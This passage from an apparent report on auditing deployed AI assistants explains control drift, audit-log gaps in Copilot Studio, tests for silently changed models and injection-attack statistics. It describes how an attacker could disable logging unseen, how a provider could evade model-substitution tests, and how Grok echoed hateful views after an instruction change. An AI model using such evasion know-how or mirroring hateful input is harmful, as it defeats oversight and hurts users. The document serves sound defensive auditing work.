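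The next change was unintended. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to other code in the system restored instructions that xAI had withdrawn. Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and ran experiments to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025) quotes its results. One line told Grok to reflect the tone and context of a user's post, and xAI found that this made Grok reinforce hateful views already present in a conversation. The fault was "independent of the underlying language model", xAI said in a passage quoted in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts*. A test of the model by itself would therefore have missed it.

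Someone who compared only the published instructions with their previous version might have missed it too, because the old lines came from other code. An auditor would need a record of the complete text that reached the model. Outsiders also can't tell how much the published edits contributed, because those edits came only days earlier and the public has only xAI's explanation.

xAI's accounts don't mention a leak of private data. But if the insurer relied on a standing instruction to keep motor handlers out of injury files, a similar update could remove that instruction without anyone choosing to.

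### Three faults in serving Claude

A rented model's behaviour can also change when its name and settings haven't. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults in the computers and software running its Claude models made answers worse that August and September. Anthropic reports no failure of a security control, but a control that relies on a model's answers can fail when those answers get worse.

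The longest fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers distributed work among servers unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic started deploying a fix on 4 September and finished on every platform in the middle of the month.

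On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers, which caused Claude to occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious mistakes in code. The fault affected Sonnet 4 until 2 September and, according to Willison (2025), two Opus models for 56.5 hours.

The last fault came from a repair. A model writes by calculating how probable each possible next word is, then choosing among the likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable word, so it added a workaround. In late August 2025, engineers corrected what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a different error, in a shortcut for finding the most probable words, which the workaround had been hiding without anyone realising it. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September.

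Users noticed the decline before Anthropic did. Some complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September.

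An outside tester could easily have missed the routing fault. If 0.8% of requests go to a wrong server, a tester who sends 100 independent requests has about a 55% chance of hitting one at least once. But the requests weren't independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. A tester who sent all 100 in one conversation would probably have seen the fault either never or almost every time. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, while the others saw nothing unusual. Their contradictory reports made the cause harder to find.

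Anthropic has since promised to run its quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use. Testing a copy of the model on a correctly configured server would not have revealed the routing error.

### Six months at the insurer

Suppose the insurer's assistant passes all 800 access checks in January. Over the next six months the insurer and the software firm make these changes:

| Month | Change | Reason | Why it looked safe |
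|---|---|---|---|
| February | The insurer lets the assistant's service account read every claim file until the end of the month | A nightly program has to count storm claims | Handlers' questions still use their own permissions |
| March | The software firm uses that account to write a summary of each claim for supervisors | Supervisors spend hours reading long files | Supervisors may see every file |
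| April | The administrator who was going to end February's exception leaves | She found another job | Her replacement takes over all the staff accounts |
| May | The insurer gives the motor and injury parts of an accident a single claim number | Customers disliked having two | Each document keeps its own permissions |
| June | The software firm switches off a filter for medical terms | It blocked garage quotes for "shock absorbers" | The document store already protects injury files |
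| July | The insurer lets handlers read the summaries of claims they are working on | Supervisors find the summaries useful | Handlers can already open those claims |

In July, a motor claims handler opens a crash summary and finds the driver's diagnosis in it. The program that wrote the summary had read both the motor and the injury documents, because they now share a claim number and its service account can open everything.

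If any one of the changes in February, March, May and July had not been made, the diagnosis would not have leaked to the handler. For example, July's decision would have been safe under the old numbering, because a motor claim then contained only motor documents. The administrator's departure and the missing filter each removed a chance to prevent the leak, but they didn't cause it.

A review of the settings would find only one clear case of configuration drift, the service account's access after the end of February. The insurer and the software firm had approved the other technical changes. Motor handlers' permissions in the document store are the same as in January, and the store still blocks them from opening injury files. The software firm knows which account writes the summaries but may not know what the new claim numbers mean. The insurer does, but it may have forgotten the account.

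Reviewing each change more carefully would not necessarily have helped. Six changes can form 57 different groups of two or more, and ten changes can form 1,013. Nobody can examine that many combinations, but a tester with a motor handler's account could have found the leak by opening the summary of one test claim that had both motor and injury documents under one number. None of the claims in January's test had both.

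## Detecting drift by repeated tests

Nobody can examine every combination of changes in advance, but an auditor can keep checking their effects. To do this, the auditor must compare current settings with the approved baseline, and current behaviour with the results of earlier tests.

The insurer's six months show why settings comparisons and behavioural tests both matter. On 1 March, a settings comparison would have found the service account's expired exception. A behavioural test would have found nothing, because no motor handler could yet see anything the account had read. By July, only a behavioural test would have revealed the leaked diagnosis.

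### Comparing settings with the baseline

The auditor needs to know exactly what people approved. The insurer can keep a *versioned record*, in which every change creates a dated copy that lists who made the change and why, and the old copies stay available. For the claims assistant, the record should cover the standing instructions, filters, storage periods, permissions, connected tools and exact model identifier.

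Software can detect changes by calculating a *hash* of each item, a fingerprint that changes if the text does. If tonight's hash of the standing instructions differs from the approved one, at least one character has changed, and a comparison with the approved copy shows which. The software should hash the complete text that reaches the model, because instructions that xAI had withdrawn from Grok returned through other code. But it has to leave out details that vary with each request, such as the handler's name and the time, or the hash will change every time.

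An *automated policy check* compares the settings with a rule, so it can catch a setting that breaks the insurer's promise even if the insurer approved it. If the insurer had approved a 90-day expiry for prompts, the hash would still match, but a check that no store keeps prompts for more than 30 days would catch it. A check that no program can read injury files without a current exception would have flagged the service account on 1 March.

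In a *permission review*, managers go through a list of who can open which files and confirm that each person still needs the access. Software can produce the list and mark rights that nobody has used for months, but it can't detect that a handler changed teams if nobody recorded the move. Managers with hundreds of names to check may approve them all. An auditor can test for this by adding an invented employee with access to every injury file and seeing whether the manager objects.

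These checks cover only settings that the insurer or the software firm can read. They would miss a deletion program that skips a store despite a correct setting, and any change inside the model provider's systems. Many also depend on a log of who changed what, and the log may be incomplete.

### Datadog's tests of Copilot Studio

Companies use Microsoft Copilot Studio to build their own AI agents. Microsoft's documentation lists the administrative actions that its audit log records by default, but Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) shows that changes to an agent could go unrecorded. A security team could therefore be wrong to take an empty log as evidence that nobody has changed an agent.

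In late August 2025, researchers at Datadog, which sells security monitoring, created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. They waited 24 hours for late entries, then searched the log. It contained no record of four kinds of action:

- changing how users sign in to the agent;
- changing the settings that log its conversations;
- sharing the agent with other users;
- publishing a new version.

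An attacker with editing rights could have removed the sign-in requirement, switched off the conversation log, published the agent and questioned it anonymously. The security team would have had no record of the changes or the conversations.

Datadog reported the gap on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced it, rated it "important" and deployed a fix. Datadog then kept testing.

| Date of test or report | What the log recorded | What that result alone would suggest |
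|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | None of the four actions | The log has a gap |
| 15 October 2025 | All four | Microsoft has closed the gap |
| 13 November 2025 | Two of the four | Microsoft closed only half of it |
| 16 January 2026 | One of the two missing actions, but only sometimes | It depends on the attempt |

The two actions that went missing again were changes to the sign-in requirement and to the conversation log, probably the ones an attacker would most want to hide. Logging of both was still inconsistent when Datadog published its account in March 2026. Microsoft had told Datadog on 2 March that its engineers could not reproduce the fault.

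Together, the October and November results suggest control drift. A company that stopped testing after October would have closed the finding and trusted the log from then on, while one that first tested in November would not have known that the log had ever worked. The August result alone does not suggest drift, because Datadog had no earlier result and the log may never have recorded those actions.

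The fault may instead have been intermittent all along. If the log recorded each of the two actions half the time at random, a single test in October would still have found both with a probability of 25%. Datadog doesn't say how often it repeated that test. If an auditor performed each action ten times, such a log would record all twenty only about once in a million tests. An intermittent fault could also explain why Microsoft's engineers failed to reproduce it, but so could a difference between their account and Datadog's. A customer should therefore test in its own account, even after the supplier's test has passed.

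Datadog originally reported a fifth missing action, but Microsoft decided the log was working as intended in that case and changed the documentation. An auditor who compared the log with the new documentation would find no fault, so the versioned record should also include the supplier's documentation.

The problem extends beyond Copilot Studio. Press reports summarised in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* describe a separate 2025 defect that let people use Microsoft 365 Copilot to access sensitive files without leaving a record in the audit log.

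The insurer's auditor can test the log like any other control. At regular intervals, the auditor makes a harmless, approved change, such as adding a word to a test instruction, and checks that the log records it. The auditor should also read the current settings directly to catch changes the log missed.

### Comparing behaviour with earlier behaviour

For the claims assistant, the auditor can combine a fixed test set, fresh attacks and scheduled marker records.

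The fixed test set contains the 800 access checks and a collection of attacks, which the auditor runs in the same way each time. Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical example to explain why the conditions have to match. If more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new treatment is better. Similarly, attack success rates from January and July are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. Both tests need the same definition of a forbidden result, the same mix of files and goals, and the same number of tries per goal.

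Fresh attacks cover what attackers have learned since January. The auditor reports the success rate of these attacks separately because it isn't comparable with the rate for the fixed set. An attack that succeeds in July can join the fixed set for later tests. If the auditor has to replace a large part of the set, running both versions on the same day shows how much of any difference in success rate comes from the replacement.

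Scheduled marker records test controls that work over time, such as the 30-day deletion of prompts. The auditor also has to update them as the insurer's data changes. In May, the insurer began giving the motor and injury parts of an accident a single claim number, so the auditor should have added a marked claim with both kinds of document. The original 800 checks can stay unchanged so their results remain comparable.

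### How many attempts a comparison needs

When ordinary software enforces a permission, one wrong "allow" shows that the control has failed. Detecting drift in a control that depends on a model's answers requires statistics, because the number of successful attacks varies by chance between test runs.

Suppose 2% of injection attacks succeeded in January and the auditor wants to notice if the true rate rises to 5%. The auditor has to choose a *significance level*, which is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and a *power*, which is the chance of detecting a rise of that size. Common choices are 5% and 80%. For a two-sided test, the number of independent attempts needed on each date is approximately:

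*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.02 and *p*₂ = 0.05, the result is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009, or about 585. A slightly more precise version of the formula gives 588, so the auditor needs roughly 590 attempts on each date. The auditor can expect about 12 successes in January and 30 in July.

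| Change in the true rate | Attempts needed on each date |
|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | about 3,800 |
| 2% to 5% | about 590 |
| 2% to 10% | about 140 |

With only 100 attempts on each date, the auditor would have at most about a one in five chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5%. A finding of "no significant change" from such a test would be weak evidence that the assistant had not changed.

Auditors can learn more by running the same attacks on both dates than by comparing totals alone. Suppose that of 590 attacks, 20 failed in January but succeeded in July, and two did the opposite. McNemar's test compares these two counts. If nothing had changed, an attack would be as likely to switch in one direction as the other, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 2 would be about 1 in 8,000. Comparing only the total number of successful attacks, 12 in January and 30 in July, would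 give a probability of about 1 in 200.

### False alarms

An auditor who tests every day will eventually get a false alarm. If nothing has changed and each of 30 independent daily tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in the month is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Staff who investigate several false alarms may start to ignore the real ones.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. For 30 tests and an overall limit of 5%, the auditor raises an alarm only if a result would occur by chance less than 0.17% of the time. To detect a rise from 2% to 5% with 80% power, the auditor would then need about 1,190 attempts on each date, twice as many as without the correction.

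Daily tests aren't independent if the auditor compares all of them with the same January sample. If January's attacks happened to succeed less often than usual, every later result would look like a rise. The Bonferroni correction still keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but a larger January sample would make the comparison more accurate.

### Testing for a silently changed model

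A rented model can change while its name stays the same, as the faults in Anthropic's servers showed. Running the full set of attacks every hour to look for such changes would be expensive. Researchers have developed cheaper tests that use harmless prompts to check whether the model's output has changed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared two collections of answers to the same prompts. One collection comes from a trusted copy of the model, or from the same service at an earlier date, and the other comes from the service today. The test measures how often two answers have the same word or part of a word in the same position. It then calculates:

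distance = similarity within the first collection + similarity within the second − 2 × similarity between them

If pairs of answers from January match in 30% of positions, pairs from July in 28%, and mixed pairs in only 20%, the distance is 0.30 + 0.28 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.18. To test whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the output has changed.

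The test detected alterations such as compressing or watermarking the model with a median power of 77.4%, using 20 to 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them differed from the versions Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. In another experiment, they trained a model further on programming text and could detect the change from how the model continued Wikipedia passages. An auditor may therefore notice a change without asking about the subject it was meant to affect.

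Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested such methods against a provider trying to avoid detection. When only 20% of the answers came from a compressed version of the model, the power of Gao and colleagues' test fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. A provider could also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the right model. Asking the model what it was didn't help much, because it could name at most its model family and developer, and a standing instruction could make it name a different model.

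Cai and colleagues found no software-only method that would reliably catch a provider determined to hide a change of model. They suggest running models on hardware that can prove which program and model it is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced output, measured in words per second, by less than 3%, but the provider has to agree to install the hardware. Accidental changes are easier to detect because nobody is trying to hide them.

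#### Tests cheap enough to run every hour

Some services return, along with the answer, the logarithms of the highest probabilities the model calculated for each next token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x", asked for one token of output and recorded these values. They did this ten times on each occasion and compared the averages across occasions, because the values fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same.

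The researchers made many small alterations to five open models and measured how often each test gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Their test did so 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the test by Gao and colleagues and 50% for guessing. It could also detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year with their test, compared with $146 with Gao and colleagues' test.

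They then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the score rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also passed a fixed minimum. Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details, although one, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. The method also works only if the service returns the probabilities, and 23% of the reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter did so.

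*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the model's answers. The method sets the randomness of the answers to its minimum, at which a model normally begins its answer the same way each time. For some prompts, however, two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely, and the model alternates between them. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that the same token appears every time.

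The auditor needs more than one such prompt. If the tie is intact and the auditor asks three times, all three answers will begin the same way by chance in a quarter of tests. With five independent prompts, this would happen for all five only about once in 1,000 tests. A test using five prompts with three answers each scored 90% on the same kind of measure and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next-best text-only method scored 88% but cost $67.

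Daily tests of 53 endpoints over 23 days detected eight lasting changes. Public records confirmed one of them. The hosting company Together AI had announced that requests for one of Mistral's models would go to a different, larger model. A customer who missed the announcement would have kept the old name in its settings and received answers from the larger model.

#### What an alarm means

Providers often adjust how a model runs without replacing it, for example by adding a standing instruction or penalising repeated words. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish such adjustments from the secret use of a cheaper model for some requests. It scores how surprising each answer would be if the promised model had written it, then corrects for any shift that affects all the answers. It raises an alarm if too many answers still look unusual.

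TokenRhythm tested the method with 200 requests per audit. Each audit cost less than $0.16 and took a few minutes of computing. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected it in at least 69% of audits in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, it never detected the substitute, even with 400 requests. The highest false alarm rate on 26 honest endpoints was 6.9%.

The company also adjusted two older tests to tolerate the same legitimate variations, but neither could detect a 10% substitution in its main comparison. One was Gao and colleagues' test. The other, which *DiFR* (2025) describes, ranks each answer against about 100 answers from the auditor's own copy of the model. *API-TAIL* also requires such a copy, so an insurer that rents a closed model can't use it.

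| Test | What the auditor needs | Reported accuracy | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues (2024) | Text of about 10 answers per prompt | 77.4% median power | Under $1 per audit |
| Log probability tracking (2025) | Log probabilities | 91.5%, where guessing gives 50% | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| Nearly tied prompts (2026) | First word of each answer | 90%, where guessing gives 50% | $2.20 a year, hourly |
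| *API-TAIL* (2026) | Text and a copy of the model | At least 69% power in 13 of 16 settings | Under $0.16 per audit, plus computing |

The accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, since the researchers tested different kinds of change.

The right test depends on what the auditor wants to find. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a test for substituted models flagged a different underlying model in 78% of cases but a small change in the randomness setting in only 8%. That suits someone who suspects a provider of secretly switching models. The insurer, however, may also care about the randomness setting, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that increasing randomness gave a larger number of harmful requests at least a small chance of success. The tests Chauvin developed with two groups of colleagues are meant to detect any change, but they don't identify its cause.

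A changed model may be as secure as the old one, or more secure. An alarm is therefore a reason to repeat the access checks and attacks. These tests don't cover the document store, the deletion program or the handlers' permissions, so the auditor learns nothing about them if no alarm sounds.

### When the measuring instrument changes

A rise in the attack success rate from 2% to 5% may come from a change in the test rather than in the assistant. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight automated graders to the same 1,040 answers from two models. Human graders put the models' attack success rates at 4.2% and 5.0%, while the automated graders gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. Changing only one grader's threshold for counting an attack as successful reduced the overall rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. An insurer that switched graders between January and July could therefore see the rate rise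 or fall even if the assistant behaved identically.

A grader can also produce a plausible total while misjudging many answers. People had marked 48 of the 1,040 answers as successful attacks. One grader missed 35 of them and wrongly flagged 45 others, for a total of 58 flags, or 5.6%. That is close to the human rate of 4.6%, but more than three-quarters of the grader's flags were wrong. Because similar totals can hide such errors, the auditor should compare the grader's individual judgements with those of people.

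The auditor keeps the January answers and regrades them in July with the new grader to separate a change of grader from a change in the assistant. If January's rate rises from 2% to 4.8% on regrading, the change of grader caused most of the apparent increase to 5% in July. Answers from tests with invented claim files are easier to keep because they contain no customer data. A rented model used as the grader can also change without notice, so the auditor should rerun it on a set of human-graded answers at every test.

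*A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that even an unchanged grader can become less accurate on new attacks or a new model. One remedy it proposes is to multiply the measured rate by the grader's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose the grader flagged 2% of answers in January with 90% precision, and 5% in July with 40% precision. The corrected rates are 1.8% and 2.0%, so nearly all of the rise came from false alarms. This correction doesn't account for successful attacks that the grader missed.

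Attacks can also become outdated. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that fixed attacks rarely succeeded against some defences, but attacks adapted to those defences succeeded up to 50% of the time. If the insurer's fixed set contains only well-known attacks, their success rate may stay near zero for years while the assistant becomes easier to attack in new ways.

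Repairs can also make a test set less useful. After each audit, the software firm will probably fix the failures it has seen, and it may do so by blocking those particular wordings. The auditor can check for this by keeping part of the test set secret. If the success rate of the attacks the firm knows falls from 5% to zero, but similar secret attacks still succeed 5% of the time, the firm has blocked the known attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. Once the firm has seen the secret attacks, the auditor needs new ones.

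### What a fixed test set can show

Some testers object to relying on fixed sets at all. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* argues that a battery of existing prompts "can never indicate security". Developers can patch a model against known prompts, and people can keep inventing new attacks. In NVIDIA's view, a low score on such a battery still reveals weaknesses.

Repeating a fixed set of attacks can show that an assistant's resistance has changed, even though the set omits too many other attacks to show that the assistant is secure. Similarly, a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too low still shows that someone has gained five. If the assistant blocked every attack in the set in January and fails against 12 of them in July, its resistance to those attacks has very probably weakened. The auditor has to use the same grader and conditions each time, and repeat the successful attacks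 to rule out chance.

A falling success rate is harder to interpret, since it could reflect better security, outdated attacks or a fix that works only on the tested attacks. An unchanged result is evidence only about the cases in the test set. For example, the insurer's assistant could have passed all 800 of January's access checks again in July even while motor handlers were reading diagnoses in claim summaries.

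## How long an audit result stays valid

The claims assistant's January result was accurate at the time, but by July the insurer could no longer use it to tell whether motor handlers could read diagnoses. The insurer therefore needs to know how long it can rely on a result, as well as what the auditor found.

### What expires

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) defines the *temporal validity* of an audit result as the period over which the result accurately describes what the audited model returns. For a deployed system, this is how long a verified statement about a control remains true of the system in use.

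An audit's conclusion can become false even though its test record stays true. The assistant disclosed no marker in 520 "deny" checks in January, and that will always be true, but the conclusion that it keeps injury files from motor handlers may no longer be true today. A less precise conclusion can stay true longer. A small change in the rate makes "the attack success rate is 2%" false, while "the rate is below 10%" can stay true after a larger change.

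Suppose again that each change to the system has an independent 2% chance of breaking a control. After *n* changes, the chance that the control still works is 0.98^*n*, which falls to about 90% after five changes and about 50% after 34. An insurer that makes 50 changes a year would reach those points after roughly five weeks and eight months. An insurer can estimate its own percentage from repeated tests. If three of the last 100 changes broke a control, 3% is a reasonable first estimate.

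### Facchini's argument

Facchini, of the Technical University of Munich, considers organisations that rent a language model from a provider. The core of the argument has three premises:

1. An audit describes the model that one name returned on one date.
2. The provider controls changes to what that name returns.
3. The customer may not see a change, because neither the old audit report nor the model's answers reveal it.

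If all three are true, the evidence can expire without the customer or a regulator noticing. The customer then has to answer for a model it doesn't control, using evidence about a model that may no longer be in use.

Facchini distinguishes two ways this can happen. In *version drift*, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example by altering servers, safety filters or default settings. Anthropic did this openly on 1 July 2026, when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or withdraws the model offered under a given name. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Either kind can cause control drift, but a control that doesn't rely on the model can keep working after both.

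Facchini also argues that some properties belong to a whole class of models. If companies train their models on similar data, the models may share a bias that will outlast any one of them. An audit's finding that the bias exists could then remain correct even after its estimate of the bias's size is out of date.

### 248,400 investment decisions

To test this, Facchini had language models play a venture capitalist. Each model read a short pitch for a start-up with a description of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's gender, origin and university varied. Half of the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest less prestigious universities in the same countries. Each model judged each of the 216 founder profiles 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run.

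| Date | Models | Pitches | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |

The models came from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, with Anthropic added from the second date. By then, Google and Mistral had retired their original models, and the platform that hosted DeepSeek's had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name. Facchini sent it the same prompts as the year before.

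The study measures the advantage of an elite university with Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two averages relative to how widely the individual values vary:

*d* = (average for elite founders − average for other founders) / standard deviation

In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave elite founders €16,950 more on average than other founders. The standard deviation was about €36,000, so *d* was 0.47. In 2026, the difference was €12,966 and *d* was 0.37. If the amounts followed a bell curve, a random elite founder would have received more than a random non-elite founder about 63% of the time in 2025 and 60% in 2026.

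Whether this fall is statistically significant depends on what counts as an independent observation. If each call counts as one, a difference this large would occur by chance 2.9% of the time, after correcting for testing nine effects. But the study used only 36 founder names, and repeated calls with the same name, like repeated attacks with the same wording, may not be independent. If each name counts as one observation instead, the corrected probability is 58.5%. The nine effects together changed significantly even when counted by name, with a probability of 0.5%. So GPT-4.1's overall pattern of preferences probably changed, but the study doesn't show that the advantage of an elite university shrank.

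In the October run, GPT-4.1's *d* was 0.38, almost the same as five weeks earlier, so the difference over the year looks unusual for this model. Other models were less steady. Claude Fable 5.1's *d* rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over the same five weeks, although the model name returned with each answer had not changed. GPT-5.6 Sol's *d* rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. Facchini repeated the test only once for each model and can't say whether the change in Claude was real or noise. More repetitions in 2025 would have shown how much GPT-4.1 normally varied.

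The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. Elite founders had an advantage in all 16 runs of the original pitch, and the advantage was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. A 2025 audit finding that these models favoured elite founders would still have been correct a year later.

The bias could also shift from one outcome to another. DeepSeek's newer model gave funded elite founders €9,403 more than other funded founders, down from €30,435 for the older model. But the gap in how often the two groups received any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Someone who compared only the amounts would have reported an improvement. An auditor of the claims assistant could make the same mistake by repeating only direct questions after the leak had moved to the summaries.

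Facchini formed the hypotheses about changing models after collecting the data for the first two dates, and calls those results a consistency check, not a confirmation. The cause of the change in GPT-4.1 is unknown. There is no record of which model produced the 2025 answers, and OpenAI could have changed how it ran the model or replaced it under the same name. Facchini interprets the change as version drift but doesn't claim to have established this.

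### What providers promise

Facchini also examined 43 passages from the documentation, policies and contracts of the five providers and Together AI, the platform that hosted DeepSeek's models. The table shows how much notice these companies say they give before retiring a generally available model.

| Company | Stated minimum | What happened to a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice for GPT-4.1 |
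| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 is still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Facchini found only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None | About 3.5 months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

In both cases where Facchini could compare the notice a provider gave with its stated minimum, the notice was shorter. No contract in the sample guaranteed a stable model or a notice period for a particular model. One person classified the passages, with help from a language model, so nobody has measured whether a second reader would agree. Large customers may have negotiated better terms.

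OpenAI's list of retirements confirms that the company announced GPT-4.1's shutdown on 14 October 2026 and set it for 14 January 2027. Its policy allows less than six months' notice for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no reason given. A customer on OpenAI's developer forum complained on 30 October that the notice was too short. However, the same list shows that OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, announcing on 11 June that they would shut down on 11 December. Two short notices therefore don't show that providers usually break their policies.

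Where a customer rents the model can matter too. In a copy of its Azure documentation from April 2026, Microsoft promises to keep generally available versions of OpenAI's models for at least 12 months, plus six more for existing customers. If an annual audit takes place early in a version's life, that version could still be available when the next audit is due. But the promise doesn't guarantee that the model will keep running in the same way.

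Facchini's third premise is weaker for retirements than for other changes. OpenAI emails customers who actively use a model and publishes a machine-readable shutdown date, so the software firm behind the claims assistant could check it every day. Version drift is harder to detect. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that the same model's output may change as a result. Four of the six companies offer fixed model names, but only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model behind a fixed name will stay the same. That promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. The tests for silently changed models can detect some of these differences.

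Suppose the claims assistant used GPT-4.1 and the auditor finished on 30 September 2026. Two weeks later the insurer would have learned that the model would be available for only three more months. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both the old and the new model, then compare their outputs, speed and cost. The insurer would also need to repeat the attacks and access checks on the replacement before January.

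Facchini proposes that providers announce changes in advance and identify the exact model version in every answer. This would reveal a replacement like Google's but might not reveal version drift, since Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same name in September and October. Facchini also suggests auditing a provider's successive models for properties they share. That would help a regulator decide whether a risk is likely to persist, but the insurer would still have to test the model it uses.

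### Which security results depend on the model

Facchini studied fairness, and investment decisions come almost entirely from the model. Many security and privacy controls don't.

| Audited result | What could end its validity | Does a change of model matter? |
|---|---|---|
| The document store keeps injury files out of the model's input | New permissions, connectors or retrieval code | Hardly |
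| The model obeys an instruction not to discuss injuries | Edited instructions, a new model or a new attack | Yes |
| The deletion program clears the insurer's stores after 30 days | A new store, a failed program or a legal hold | Hardly |
| The provider keeps no prompts | A new feature, new terms or a legal hold | Yes, if the new model has different retention terms |
| Software removes names from the logs | A new detector or a different mix of customers | Yes, if a model finds the names |
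| Nobody can identify a customer from the logs | New public information or better search tools | The attacker's model matters more than the insurer's |

In the insurer's six months, all six changes happened at the insurer or the software firm, and the diagnosis leaked although the model provider changed nothing. For access controls, Facchini is too optimistic in arguing that a traditional audit works when an organisation runs the model itself and decides when it changes. The insurer and the software firm controlled every relevant setting and still didn't notice that January's result was no longer valid.

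Audit results about anonymity can expire for reasons outside both the insurer and its suppliers, and the three premises don't cover this case. Using a fixed version name would not protect the insurer from it.

The idea of properties shared by a whole class applies well to AI models. In Gray Swan's 2025 competition, every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour. An auditor who finds that only an instruction protects the injury files can therefore expect this weakness to remain after the model is replaced. A low attack success rate depends on the particular model and attacks, so it is much less likely to carry over to a new model. This means findings of failure can stay valid longer than passes.

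### Calendar, triggered and continuous audits

An organisation can schedule audits by date, carry them out after certain changes or run automated checks all the time.

The best argument for calendar audits is that they don't depend on anyone recognising a dangerous change. An outside auditor comes every January, even if every employee thinks the system is unchanged, and may examine a claim summary that no existing test covers. A regulator can also easily check whether an organisation missed the date. The main objection is the delay. A fault that appears at a random time between annual audits goes undetected for six months on average and up to a year. Quarterly audits would cut the average to about six weeks but cost roughly four times as much.

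Triggered audits focus effort on the times when risk changes. Facchini recommends treating a retirement notice, a redirected model name or a changed technical fingerprint as a reason for a new audit. The insurer could also treat new tools, new data sources and any change to read access as triggers. But someone has to notice the change and recognise that it matters, and few people would have called the insurer's new claim numbers a security change. A company may also be tempted to describe a change as minor if a major one would require an expensive audit.

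Continuous checks can reveal a failure within hours, even if nobody announced or recognised the change that caused it. They cost little to run once written, but they find only the failures they test for. The original 800 access checks, for example, could have passed every night in July. The people who run the checks may also work for the company that would prefer the checks to pass.

Automated checks can also depend on triggers without anyone realising it. Software firms often run security tests whenever they release new code, so the tests don't run when the model provider changes the model. Scheduling the tests every night solves this.

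The insurer could sensibly run the marker checks nightly, repeat the attacks after any change of model or data source, and have an outside auditor look for new kinds of failure once a year. Each audit result could have its own expiry conditions. For example, the result for injections hidden in garage quotes might expire after six months, or as soon as the model name, instructions or tools changed, and the insurer would then have to repeat the test.

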